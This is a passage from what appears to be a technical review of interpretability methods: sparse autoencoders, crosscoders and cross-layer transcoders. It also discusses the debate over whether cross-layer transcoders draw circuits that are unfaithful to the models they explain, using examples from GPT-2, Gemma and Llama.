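Balcells and colleagues estimated how many features continue from one layer to the next by running 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and correlating the activations of features in neighbouring layers. When they required a correlation of at least 0.95 to count a feature as continuing, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

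A feature could seem to disappear because the next layer's SAE has no feature for it, even though the model still represents it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE fails to reconstruct, and found no evidence of them there. Some may have merged or split. For example, a layer-2 feature for Estonia is active almost only when two layer-1 features are both active, one for Baltic places and one for names connected with Estonia. A layer-2 feature for the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science leads to a layer-4 feature for evidence in court. Whether the broader feature counts as surviving at layer 4 depends on how strict the criterion is.

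Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, matched features by direction instead, in a study of 3.9 million features from six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On the same GPT-2 Small SAEs that Balcells and colleagues used, 86.8% of layer-0 features had no match at layer 1 with a cosine of at least 0.3. From layer 1 to layer 2, only 16.0% had no match. At later steps 60–70% of features persisted, far more than the roughly 20% that Balcells and colleagues' test would suggest. Because the SAEs were the same, the difference comes from the criterion and the cut-off. A cosine of 0.3 lets a feature turn by as much as 72 degrees and still count as a match, and a correlation cut-off of 0.95 excludes features that changed slightly.

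The break after layer 0 is too large to depend much on such choices. Cho and colleagues attribute it to layer 0 mainly encoding which token is present, before attention brings in information from other tokens. They found 364 single-token features in GPT-2 Small, which respond to one vocabulary item and its variants, such as "triangle", "Triangle" and "triangles", and 331 of these were in layer 0. Studying only layer 0 would therefore give a very misleading picture of the rest of the model.

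Single-token features also keep their directions better than other features do. Between layers 0 and 1, their similarity to their best match was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for other features. Features that match very closely in direction tend to have similar descriptions too. Many of these are features for names such as "Cruz" and "Scott".

### Why two measures of change can disagree in Gemma

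In Gemma-2-2B, 82.8% of features had no match between layers 0 and 1, 51.9% had none between layers 1 and 2, and fewer than 5% had none between later layers. Cho and colleagues also compared the layers with a subspace score. They took the 50 directions along which each layer's decoder vectors vary most and measured how closely the two sets of directions line up, from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. In GPT-2 Small, the score was 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and above 0.9 later. In Gemma, it started at 0.23 and averaged only 0.51 from layer 5 onwards, which seems to contradict the finding that nearly every feature in those layers had a match.

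Both results can be true, because the subspace score covers only the 50 leading directions of a 2,304-dimensional space, and a tiny change in the dictionary can change which directions lead. Suppose a layer has 102 decoder vectors along the first axis and 100 along the second, with half of each group pointing each way. The leading direction is the first axis. If the next layer has 100 along the first axis and 102 along the second, the leading direction becomes the second axis. A subspace score based on one direction would fall from 1 to 0, even though every feature at the earlier layer still has a match with a cosine of exactly 1.

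The lenient cut-off is also part of the explanation. If every feature turned by 60 degrees, each would still have a cosine of 0.5 with its old direction and count as persisting, but the leading subspace could move a long way. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces score about 0.22 in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and about 0.12 in Gemma's 2,304. GPT-2's score of 0.26 is therefore close to chance, while Gemma's 0.51 is about four times the chance level.

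### One dictionary for all layers

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on residual stream activations from all layers, instead of training separate dictionaries and matching them afterwards. Each token provides one training example per layer, and the SAE uses the same encoder and decoder for every layer. A feature therefore has the same direction throughout the model, and researchers can see at which layers it is active. Because information stays in the residual stream unless a layer removes it, Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

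Across 10 million tokens, a typical feature was active at many layers. For any one token, however, it was usually active at only one layer, and that layer could differ between tokens.

To quantify this, they treated the layer at which a feature is active as a random variable and computed its variance. For example, if a feature is active only at layer 3 for half of its tokens and only at layer 9 for the other half, its average layer over all tokens is 6 and its variance is 3², or 9. Within each token the variance is 0, since the layer never changes. In the models they tested, with 70 million to about 3 billion parameters, the variance of a single feature across tokens was 54–88% of the variance across all features. The variance within a single token was only about 1–10% of that feature's variance.

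One likely reason is that feature directions change with depth. If the panic feature's direction changes between layers 5 and 6, a dictionary with fixed directions may need a separate entry for it at each layer, and both entries would seem to last for only one layer. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by first applying the tuned lens to every layer's activations. Each token's feature activity then spread across somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The SAE's design may also contribute. It keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature of constant strength could drop out because others grew stronger.

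Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, also share one dictionary across layers, but they add a small network that picks one layer for each input. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, their method found 22.5% more interpretable features than an ordinary SAE at the same sparsity. The dictionary includes features for particular words from shallow layers and features for longer phrases from deeper ones. Because the method reads only one layer at a time, it cannot show whether a feature continues into the next layer.

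### Crosscoders and drifting directions

A crosscoder allows a feature to change direction. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in a research note from Anthropic. Let a_l(x) be the activations at layer l for an input x. Each layer has its own encoder matrix E_l, and the crosscoder adds up their outputs to get one list of feature strengths for all L layers:

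f(x) = ReLU(E_1 a_1(x) + E_2 a_2(x) + ... + E_L a_L(x) + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer also has its own decoder matrix D_l, which reconstructs that layer from the shared strengths:

â_l(x) = D_l f(x) + c_l

Here b and c_l are constants. Training minimises the total reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ_l ||a_l(x) - â_l(x)||² + Σ_i f_i(x) (||d_i,1|| + ||d_i,2|| + ... + ||d_i,L||)

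where d_i,l is the decoder vector of feature i at layer l. The penalty charges a feature for its strength multiplied by the total length of its decoder vectors, so including a feature at a layer where it does little to reduce the error is not worthwhile. After training, the length of d_i,l indicates how strongly feature i is present at layer l, and the angle between d_i,5 and d_i,6 shows how far it turned between those layers.

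Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, because one of its features could replace the SAEs' near-copies at several layers. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

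Most features were strongest at one layer and faded before and after it. They sometimes faded abruptly but often gradually, and many had substantial decoder vectors at most or even all of the layers. Feature directions were much steadier than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Some features barely changed direction while they were present, but at least one changed direction rapidly while lasting through the whole model.

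This helps explain Lawson and colleagues' result. Features look brief when a dictionary keeps their directions fixed, but many look long-lived if the directions can change. Drift would produce this kind of difference, though it may not account for all of it, because the two studies used different models and training methods.

A further experiment suggests how drift happens. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on the MLP's output. Some features appeared on both sides, but their directions on the two sides were only weakly positively related on average. The MLP often seems to read a feature and write it back in a different direction, as in the panic example above. The old copy remains in the stream, so the direction of the combined feature changes gradually.

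The note is explicitly preliminary, and crosscoders have limits of their own. A feature has a single strength per input, shared across all layers, so a crosscoder cannot show that the feature was active at layer 5 but absent at layer 12 for a particular token, which is what Lawson and colleagues studied. A crosscoder may also merge two different features at different depths if they are always active on the same inputs. And because this version reads every layer at once, it does not show where the model computed a feature. Variants that read from only one layer, including cross-layer transcoders, are better suited to locating that computation.

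### Deleting features at different depths

A feature may have the same direction, inputs and description at two layers but a different effect at each. Cho and colleagues tested this with single-token features because the expected effect of deleting one is clear in advance. The model should become less inclined to predict that token. They chose features whose decoder vectors pointed towards a token's starting vector. Wherever such a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability). They compared this with the effect of deleting other features of similar strength from the same SAE.

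The tests covered every layer for seven combinations of model and SAE family, or 208 layer conditions. In 178 of them, deleting single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting the comparison features. But the effects were often tiny. For Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the median change in the logit was -0.0024, which reduces the odds of the token by about a quarter of one percent. For Llama-3.1-8B it was -0.37. "Causally necessary" is a strong term for the Gemma features, although most layers did show some effect in the expected direction.

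Part of the effect may also come from how Cho and colleagues chose the features, since removing any feature that points towards a token's vector might lower that token's logit. To check this, they compared single-token features with the most similarly aligned features outside that group. Single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine cases. But at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average drop was 1.91 for single-token features and 1.32 for the others, so much of the effect there was not specific to single-token features.

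Deletions had different effects in early and late layers. In Gemma-2-2B, deletions in the last quarter of the layers lowered the final logit 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in the first quarter. Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens at later layers to measure how much the deletions disturbed them. Across the two smaller Gemma models, the total disturbance was 4 to 16 times as large for early deletions as for late ones. They conclude that early features matter mainly through what later layers do with them, while late features act directly on the output.

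That is plausible, but the second comparison partly reflects how many layers come after the deletion. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it on average, and one in the last quarter has about three. If the total sums the disturbance over all later layers, it would be about seven times larger for early deletions even if every later layer were disturbed by the same amount. An average per later layer would be a fairer test.

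The direct effect also followed a different pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. It was largest at layer 1 (-1.83), stayed mostly between -0.5 and -1.0 through the middle of the model, and was -0.28 at layer 29. In Gemma-2-9B, it generally grew with depth, as in the smaller model. It isn't clear whether the models themselves explain this difference, because Cho and colleagues used a different family of SAEs for each.

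### When the SAE changes the result

Cho and colleagues had SAEs from two families for the two smaller Gemma models, Gemma Scope and a community-made set called BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features. In Gemma-3-1B, deleting single-token features had a significant effect at only 9 of 26 layers with Gemma Scope, but at 18 of 25 with BatchTopK. With Gemma Scope, 91% of deletions left the token close to its previous rank at that layer, compared with 68% for BatchTopK. A researcher using only Gemma Scope would probably conclude that the model has plenty of backup for these features, while one using only BatchTopK would think the model relies on them more.

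Individual tokens can differ even more. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, deleting the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. Cho and colleagues also matched features for the same token across the two families and deleted each one. The two deletions disturbed nearly the same number of later layers in 93% of the pairs involving code or mathematics, but in only 29% of those involving function words. These differences may arise because one dictionary spreads a common word over several features, so that deleting one leaves the others in place, while another puts most of it into a single feature.

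The SAE family can also change how a quantity seems to vary with depth. In Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope has 142 single-token features at layer 5 and 137 at layer 23, which suggests they are about equally common at both depths. BatchTopK has 25 at layer 5 and 166 at layer 23. The model is the same, so at least one of these patterns reflects the SAEs more than the layers.

It is less clear which part of the training is responsible. At layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width that used two different rules for deciding which features are active. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, while JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope also uses, applies thresholds. Deletions did more damage with JumpReLU, but BatchTopK had the larger effects in the comparison between families, so the activation rule alone doesn't explain the difference. With TopK, reducing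 the number of active features from 100 to 25 raised the average logit damage from 0.036 to 0.152, but with JumpReLU, sparsity made almost no difference. This is another reason to distrust comparisons between layers whose SAEs differ in sparsity, as the SAEs for Balagansky and colleagues' early layers did.

Cho and colleagues report a still larger contrast with a third family of SAEs, Llama Scope, where 96–98% of deletions left the token near its previous rank. This is weaker evidence than the Gemma comparisons because they used Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and used no other family on those models, so the effect of the SAEs can't be separated from that of the models.

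Even two SAEs trained on the same layer with the same settings can learn different features, because training is partly random. A researcher who finds that 30% of features have no match between layers 5 and 6 should first match two separately trained SAEs at layer 5. If 25% have no match there, most of the apparent change between layers is probably due to the SAEs. Using SAEs of the same family, width and sparsity at both layers would remove some other differences, and repeating the deletion tests with a second SAE family would show whether a causal result depends on the choice of family.

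## Cross-layer transcoders and the circuits they draw

An SAE lists the features in a layer's activations, but it does not show how the model computed them. Suppose a feature for Copenhagen at layer 5 seems to produce a feature for Denmark at layer 6. The MLP between them is non-linear, so the effect of the Copenhagen feature depends on everything else in the residual stream. Transcoders avoid this problem by imitating the MLP, which lets researchers draw a circuit as a network of features running from the prompt to the predicted token. In a cross-layer transcoder, a single feature can contribute at many layers. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting circuits have the same steps as the model's own.

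### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) takes the vector x_l that enters the MLP at layer l and predicts the MLP's output y_l. Leaving out constants,

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_l a_l

where a_l is the list of feature strengths, E_l is the encoder matrix and D_l holds the decoder vectors. Training resembles that of an SAE, except that the target is the MLP's output instead of its input. The benefit is that the direct connection between two features becomes a fixed number. If a feature at layer 5 has decoder vector d and a feature at layer 9 has encoder vector e, each unit of the first feature's strength adds d·e to the second feature's reading, apart from a rescaling that the model applies before each MLP.

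A set of PLTs often contains near-copies of the same feature at many layers. To merge them, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) at Anthropic. A CLT has the same kind of encoder at each layer, but the features of layer l can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer l adds up what all the features read so far contribute:

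ŷ_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + ... + D_(l→l) a_l

For example, D_(2→5) holds the vectors that layer-2 features add to the predicted MLP output at layer 5. Each CLT feature reads from only one layer, unlike the features of the crosscoders in the previous section. If all the cross-layer decoders are zero, the CLT is just a set of PLTs.

Training minimises

loss = Σ_l ||ŷ_l - y_l||² + λ Σ_i tanh(c a_i ||d_i||)

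The second sum covers the features of all layers, and λ and c are constants that the researcher chooses. The vector d_i joins all of feature i's decoder vectors end to end, so its length satisfies

||d_i||² = ||d_i,l||² + ||d_i,l+1||² + ... + ||d_i,L||²

where l is the layer at which the feature reads and L is the last layer. The tanh function starts at 0 and levels off at 1, which makes the penalty behave roughly like a count of active features.

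Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model averaged 88 active features per token and had a reconstruction error of 11.5%, while the largest for Haiku averaged 235 and had an error of 21.7%. With the same number of features, a CLT has more decoder parameters than a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs), by a factor of about half the number of layers. The researchers estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

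### Replacement models and attribution graphs

A researcher can replace the outputs of all of a model's MLPs with the CLT's predictions. Attention runs as usual in this replacement model, but the features at layer 10 now take as input a residual stream that includes the CLT's predictions from layers 1 to 9, so errors can build up.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two corrections. They fix the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original model, and they add back the difference between each MLP's actual output and the CLT's reconstruction of it. The resulting "local replacement model" exactly reproduces the original model's output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features follow the same steps as the original model.

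With attention fixed, all direct effects between features are linear, and the researchers can draw them as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the CLT's errors and the candidate next tokens. An edge's weight is the source's strength times its total effect on the target's reading. Suppose a Copenhagen feature read at layer 1 has strength 4, and the sum of its decoder vectors for layers 1 to 8 has a dot product of 0.5 with the encoder vector of a Denmark feature at layer 9. The edge's weight is then 4 × 0.5 = 2, plus any effect that passes through attention heads. If the weights of all the edges into the Denmark feature add up to 3, the Copenhagen feature accounts for two-thirds of its reading.

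Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that most influence the predicted token, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

One of their prompts is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball". In the graph, one path leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports, and another leads from the player's name to features about basketball. The researchers checked this in the original model by suppressing the "sport" and "Michael Jordan" groups of features separately. Each suppression had a large effect on the prediction and a smaller one on the other group, as expected if the two paths are parallel.

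The graphs show what attention heads move between tokens but not why the heads attend where they do, so they are nearly useless for explaining the induction circuit from the first section. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a repeated mention of "Aunt Sally", the graph connected the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction. It left out the step in which a head finds the token that followed the earlier "Aunt".

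### How closely the replacement follows the model

Ameisen and colleagues tested the full replacement model, without corrections, on tokens that the 18-layer model predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's in 50% of cases, a higher rate than with PLTs. Barez and colleagues still quote this figure in their 2026 survey. The result is respectable, because the test excludes the easiest tokens and one error anywhere can spoil a prediction, but the features alone often fail to produce the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

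In the corrected graphs, Ameisen and colleagues found that paths from prompt to prediction were shorter with CLTs than with PLTs across a set of test prompts. For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. CLTs also had higher average replacement scores, which measure the share of influence on the prediction that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. For a different prompt, this score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with the PLTs. The completeness score, which measures how much of each important node's direct input comes from something other than errors, was almost equal for that prompt, at 0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with the PLTs.

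Shorter paths may help explain why one gap is so much larger than the other. If 80% of the influence survives each step, 64% survives two steps and 41% survives four. Much of the CLT's advantage on the replacement score could therefore come from having fewer steps. That is a real improvement if the model itself takes few steps, but a CLT that wrongly skipped steps would gain the same advantage on the score.

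Intervention tests are better evidence. For 20 prompts, the researchers deleted each feature in the graph and measured how later features changed in the original model. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The researchers caution that such tests nearly guarantee the direct effects, because the intervention inserts the feature's own decoder vectors while attention stays fixed. The tests are therefore informative mainly about whether the indirect effects also occur.

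They also applied the same perturbation to the residual stream of the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement declined with each further layer, and the sizes of the changes diverged even more than their directions. PLTs had similar cosines, though the errors of the largest ones grew slightly faster. A graph's predictions about the effects of an intervention are therefore more trustworthy one or two layers later than ten layers later.

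*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that deleting a single CLT feature usually changed nothing, and that on average only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. It attributes this to redundancy among the features. Ameisen and colleagues usually intervene on whole groups of features, often have to set their activations well below zero to change the output, and tend to choose the range of layers with the largest effect. Their successful case studies are therefore good evidence that a group of features affects the output in the expected direction, but weaker evidence about the exact layer at which it does so.

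### When several layers compute one feature

The main argument for CLTs is that a model may compute one feature across several consecutive layers, which then act like one large MLP. This is called cross-layer superposition. A set of PLTs has to describe that one feature with a separate feature at each layer.

In many models, the norm of the residual stream also grows roughly exponentially with depth, and each layer rescales the stream before using it. If a feature's contribution stays the same while the norm doubles, the feature reaches the next layer at half its former strength. Later layers therefore have to keep adding to the feature for it to stay readable. A CLT can describe all of these additions with a single feature.

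Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The PLT graph contains a path of seven consecutive features that all represent Copenhagen, while the CLT graph replaces them with features at layer 1, which makes it easier to read. This also helps when a transcoder lacks one of the seven features, since a single missing feature can prevent a researcher from tracing a PLT path any further back.

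In the PLT graph for the same example, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the two kinds of feature reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this. The researchers acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

Other groups have found that CLTs score better than PLTs, but not by a wide margin. In a joint report by researchers from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, CLTs had higher replacement scores on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, generally even with the same number of parameters. PLTs were still "not dramatically worse". The report lists as an open question what the connections across layers correspond to in the original model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds of transcoder behaved very similarly when they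 replaced the MLPs in an image model.

### A two-step circuit drawn as one step

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues argue that CLTs merge too much computation from different layers into single features. If five layers each add a little to the same feature, one CLT feature describes them faithfully. But if layer 5 computes an intermediate result and layer 9 uses it to compute a new one, a single early feature that writes both results leaves out layer 9's computation.

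To test this with a known answer, Lange and colleagues set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true and -1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer, which they number 0, has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a - b - 1) and f = ReLU(b - a - 1)

g = ReLU(c - d - 1) and h = ReLU(d - c - 1)

If a is 1 and b is -1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g + h does the same job for c and d. Layer 1 has one neuron:

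i = ReLU(e + f + g + h - 1)

When both XORs are true, the four values add up to 2 and i is 1. Otherwise they add up to at most 1 and i is 0. Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly using eight layer-0 features, and no layer-1 feature was ever active. Four of the eight detected the four combinations of inputs that make the formula true, and wrote the intermediate results and the final answer directly. Each of the other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching outputs.

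A simplified version of such a feature shows how one step can be enough:

k = ReLU(a - b + c - d - 3)

If a and c are 1 and b and d are -1, the first four terms add up to 4 and k is 1. Changing any input lowers their sum to 2 or less, so k is 0. Four features of this kind, one for each combination of inputs that makes i 1, add up to i without computing either XOR.

The CLT therefore reproduces the network's outputs through a circuit that the network doesn't use. If a researcher stops the output of layer 0 from reaching layer 1, the network's answer is always 0. In the CLT's circuit, the answer depends directly on the inputs, so the same intervention should make no difference. PLTs trained on this network also reconstructed it perfectly, but their layer-1 features take input only from e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

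Some readers of an early version doubted that this matters. One asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give different answers, since a wrong circuit is mainly a problem if it makes wrong predictions in new situations. Such inputs are easy to find with the simplified features. If a is 1.5, b is -1.5, and c and d are 0, then e is 2 and the network gives i = 1, while k and the three features like it are all 0. A PLT that copied the real neurons would give the correct answer.

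Lange and colleagues welcomed the suggestion but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on unusual inputs, since two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers while using different steps. The reader said they cared about the steps only where those led to wrong predictions. Another reader pointed out that one layer can do the whole task and asked whether it mattered if the CLT showed it that way. Lange and colleagues answered that a CLT is meant to reveal how the original model solved the task. They have the stronger case, even by the first reader's standard, because the CLT's prediction is already wrong on ordinary inputs when the path between the layers is blocked.

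### Why the loss rewards shortcuts

The sparsity penalty is smaller for one merged feature than for separate features that write the same vectors. Suppose a feature with strength 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. The joined vector has length √9 = 3. Nine separate features of the same strength, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, have a total length of 9, so before the tanh is applied, the merged feature's penalty is a third as large.

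The tanh can further reduce the merged feature's penalty relative to the total for the nine separate features. With c = 1, the merged feature's penalty is tanh(3), or about 1.0, and the separate features' total is 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.9. With a larger c, these values approach 1 and 9, and writing to additional layers adds almost nothing to the merged feature's penalty.

The discount is reasonable when the nine vectors are copies of one feature, but it is just as large when they are successive results of a calculation. In the toy network, take an input for which the formula is true. A faithful transcoder needs two features at layer 0 and one at layer 1, with a total length of 3. A shortcut that uses a single feature to write all three results has length √3, or about 1.7. This comparison leaves out the rescaling that Lange and colleagues applied before training and the extra features the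 shortcut needs for other inputs, but it shows why training favors the shortcut.

One objection is that a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to do the same calculation. A lookup for the toy formula needs four features, one for each true combination, but if the formula joined 20 XORs instead of two, it would need 2^20, or more than a million. Lange and colleagues reply that a CLT already needs active features at its first layer to reconstruct that layer's output, so having them write to later layers adds little to the penalty. This makes some shortcuts likely, but lookups would still need more features. Lange and colleagues accept that lookups may be impractical in real language models, which would force a CLT to keep more of the intermediate steps.

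### Signs of the same problem in GPT-2 and Gemma

Nobody has a complete list of the true circuits in a real language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect evidence that early CLT features take over computation from later layers. If they do, more features should be active in the early layers. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 Small with matching settings, including 10,000 features per layer. Layer 0 of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers at all depths.

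This pattern does not appear in every CLT. One team in Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's report found that the number of active features generally increased with depth, then fell sharply in the last few layers. The teams used different training methods, so the early concentration in GPT-2 Small may depend partly on how Lange and colleagues trained their CLT.

They also compared attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B, using a public CLT and the public Gemma Scope PLTs. They added up the positive contributions to the predicted token, starting from the first layer. The total grew roughly in proportion to depth with the PLTs, but nearly all of it came from features at layers 0 and 1 with the CLT.

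The contrast is consistent with both sides of the argument. A graph attributes everything a CLT feature writes to the layer where the feature reads, so if ten layers merely amplify a feature from layer 1, a faithful CLT will attribute the whole effect to layer 1. The comparison also involves transcoders from different training projects, and the previous section showed how much the choice of SAE family can change a result for the same model.

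### Grammar or memory in the MIT licence

The most concrete evidence comes from Lange and colleagues, who examined how Gemma-2-2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The phrase is from the MIT licence, a short software licence that appears in many code files.

The graph built with per-layer transcoders has two groups of late-layer features at the word "or". One promotes all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they make "sell" the almost certain prediction. The graph suggests that this prediction comes mainly from the model's general knowledge of grammar, with a smaller contribution from memory of this particular licence.

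The CLT graph suggests instead that the model simply looks up a text it has memorised. This graph also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and one that is active at the commas in this list of verbs, but these connect mainly to features at layers 0 and 1, most of which identify individual tokens or are always active. Lange and colleagues found nothing in the graph that corresponds to the present-tense feature.

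The two explanations predict different things about new text, so the researchers tested the present-tense features on 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls, all written by a language model. The features were active where expected in 11 of the 20 prompts and in none of the controls. Pushing them moderately in the negative direction made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell" in the MIT licence. In a licence the researchers invented, the same change shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

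The researchers made these changes in the model itself, so the features' effect on verb forms does not depend on the PLT graph being right. The model cannot have memorised a newly invented licence. But steering shows what effect a direction can have, not how much it normally contributes, so the model could still rely mostly on memory for the real licence, with the grammar features contributing little. Even so, the CLT graph does seem to have left out something that influences the prediction.

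One reader suggested that the CLT might simply have missed a feature in this case. Lange and colleagues agreed that it had, but argued that the loss encourages this kind of miss, and said they were working on more examples. They also noted that without knowing the true circuit, they cannot rule out that the CLT is right and the intermediate structure is an artifact of the PLTs.

PLTs can learn structure that the original model lacks. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a single-layer transcoder to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. The correct solution uses two simple features per number, one for positive and one for negative values. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. Although the original network treats this list like any other, the transcoder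 developed a feature that recognised it and produced the whole answer at once, because activating one feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating three.

The sparsity penalty again favours memorisation here because the MIT licence is also heavily repeated text, and this bias would push PLTs towards a lookup too. They nevertheless learned a general grammar feature, which is harder to dismiss as an artefact because it works outside the licence.

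Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder can diverge only so far from the model because it has to match the model's state after every step. A CLT is less constrained because features from early layers can supply the outputs of later layers.

### Later tests and attempts at a fix

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for transcoder features that match individual neurons of the original MLP. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron. In the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) they examined, neuron features made up a small share of most dictionaries but accounted for close to half of all feature activity in late layers.

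They then compared the transcoders' Jacobians with those of the MLPs. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so it shows the mechanism better than the outputs alone. For Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone matched the MLPs' Jacobians just as closely, while the remaining features reached a similarity of about 0.05. The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting parameters. At most of the sizes they tried, most of the features that appeared in both transcoders were neuron features. PLT circuits therefore can't serve as the standard for judging CLT circuits.

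Shabalin and Piotrowski studied public CLTs of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, measuring how much of each feature's squared decoder length goes to later layers. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between -0.59 and -0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers are unfaithful. But cross-layer superposition would produce the same pattern. If many neurons in several layers compute a feature together, an accurate CLT feature should write to all those layers and should not match any one neuron.

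Researchers have made more progress on reducing the compute needed to train CLTs than on making them faithful. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduced an open library for training CLTs and used it to train one for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features per layer, in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. The paper reports replacement scores of about 0.8, but the library follows Anthropic's training recipe, so training still rewards merging steps. A higher replacement score wouldn't show that this problem is solved, since skipping steps could raise the score. Training directly on the replacement score gave unstable and noisy results.

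Lange and colleagues propose several changes, none of which they have tested systematically. The simplest is to penalize the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so that nine vectors of length 1 incur a penalty of 9 whether they belong to one feature or nine. One reader had already tried something similar on Qwen 3 models and saw little difference in how unevenly the active features were spread over the layers. They also propose letting each feature write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five, an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, and features could still skip steps within five layers but could no longer skip most of the network.

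When Olah penalised single-layer transcoders for having a Jacobian that differed from the MLP's, the memorised list's feature disappeared. Olah does not recommend matching the Jacobian exactly in real models, because superposition adds small effects to it that a transcoder should ignore. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Lange and colleagues still describe the evidence from real language models as preliminary.

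Researchers are using CLTs to draw conclusions about particular depths. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models on five languages and measured how evenly each CLT feature was active across the languages. Features in the early and late layers tended to be specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern, but a 4-layer model did not. Their claim that late features help select the output language rests on both the graphs and an experiment in which intervening on a small set of late-layer features changed that language.

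The depth of the shared features is less certain, because a CLT may place a feature earlier than the layers that compute it. Lange and colleagues suggest cutting the connection between the layers for that feature, which could settle such cases. If each layer adds to the feature independently, most of the effect should survive. If a later layer depends on the earlier layer's result, the behaviour should break down, and the circuit needs at least two steps.

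## Truth probes read at different depths

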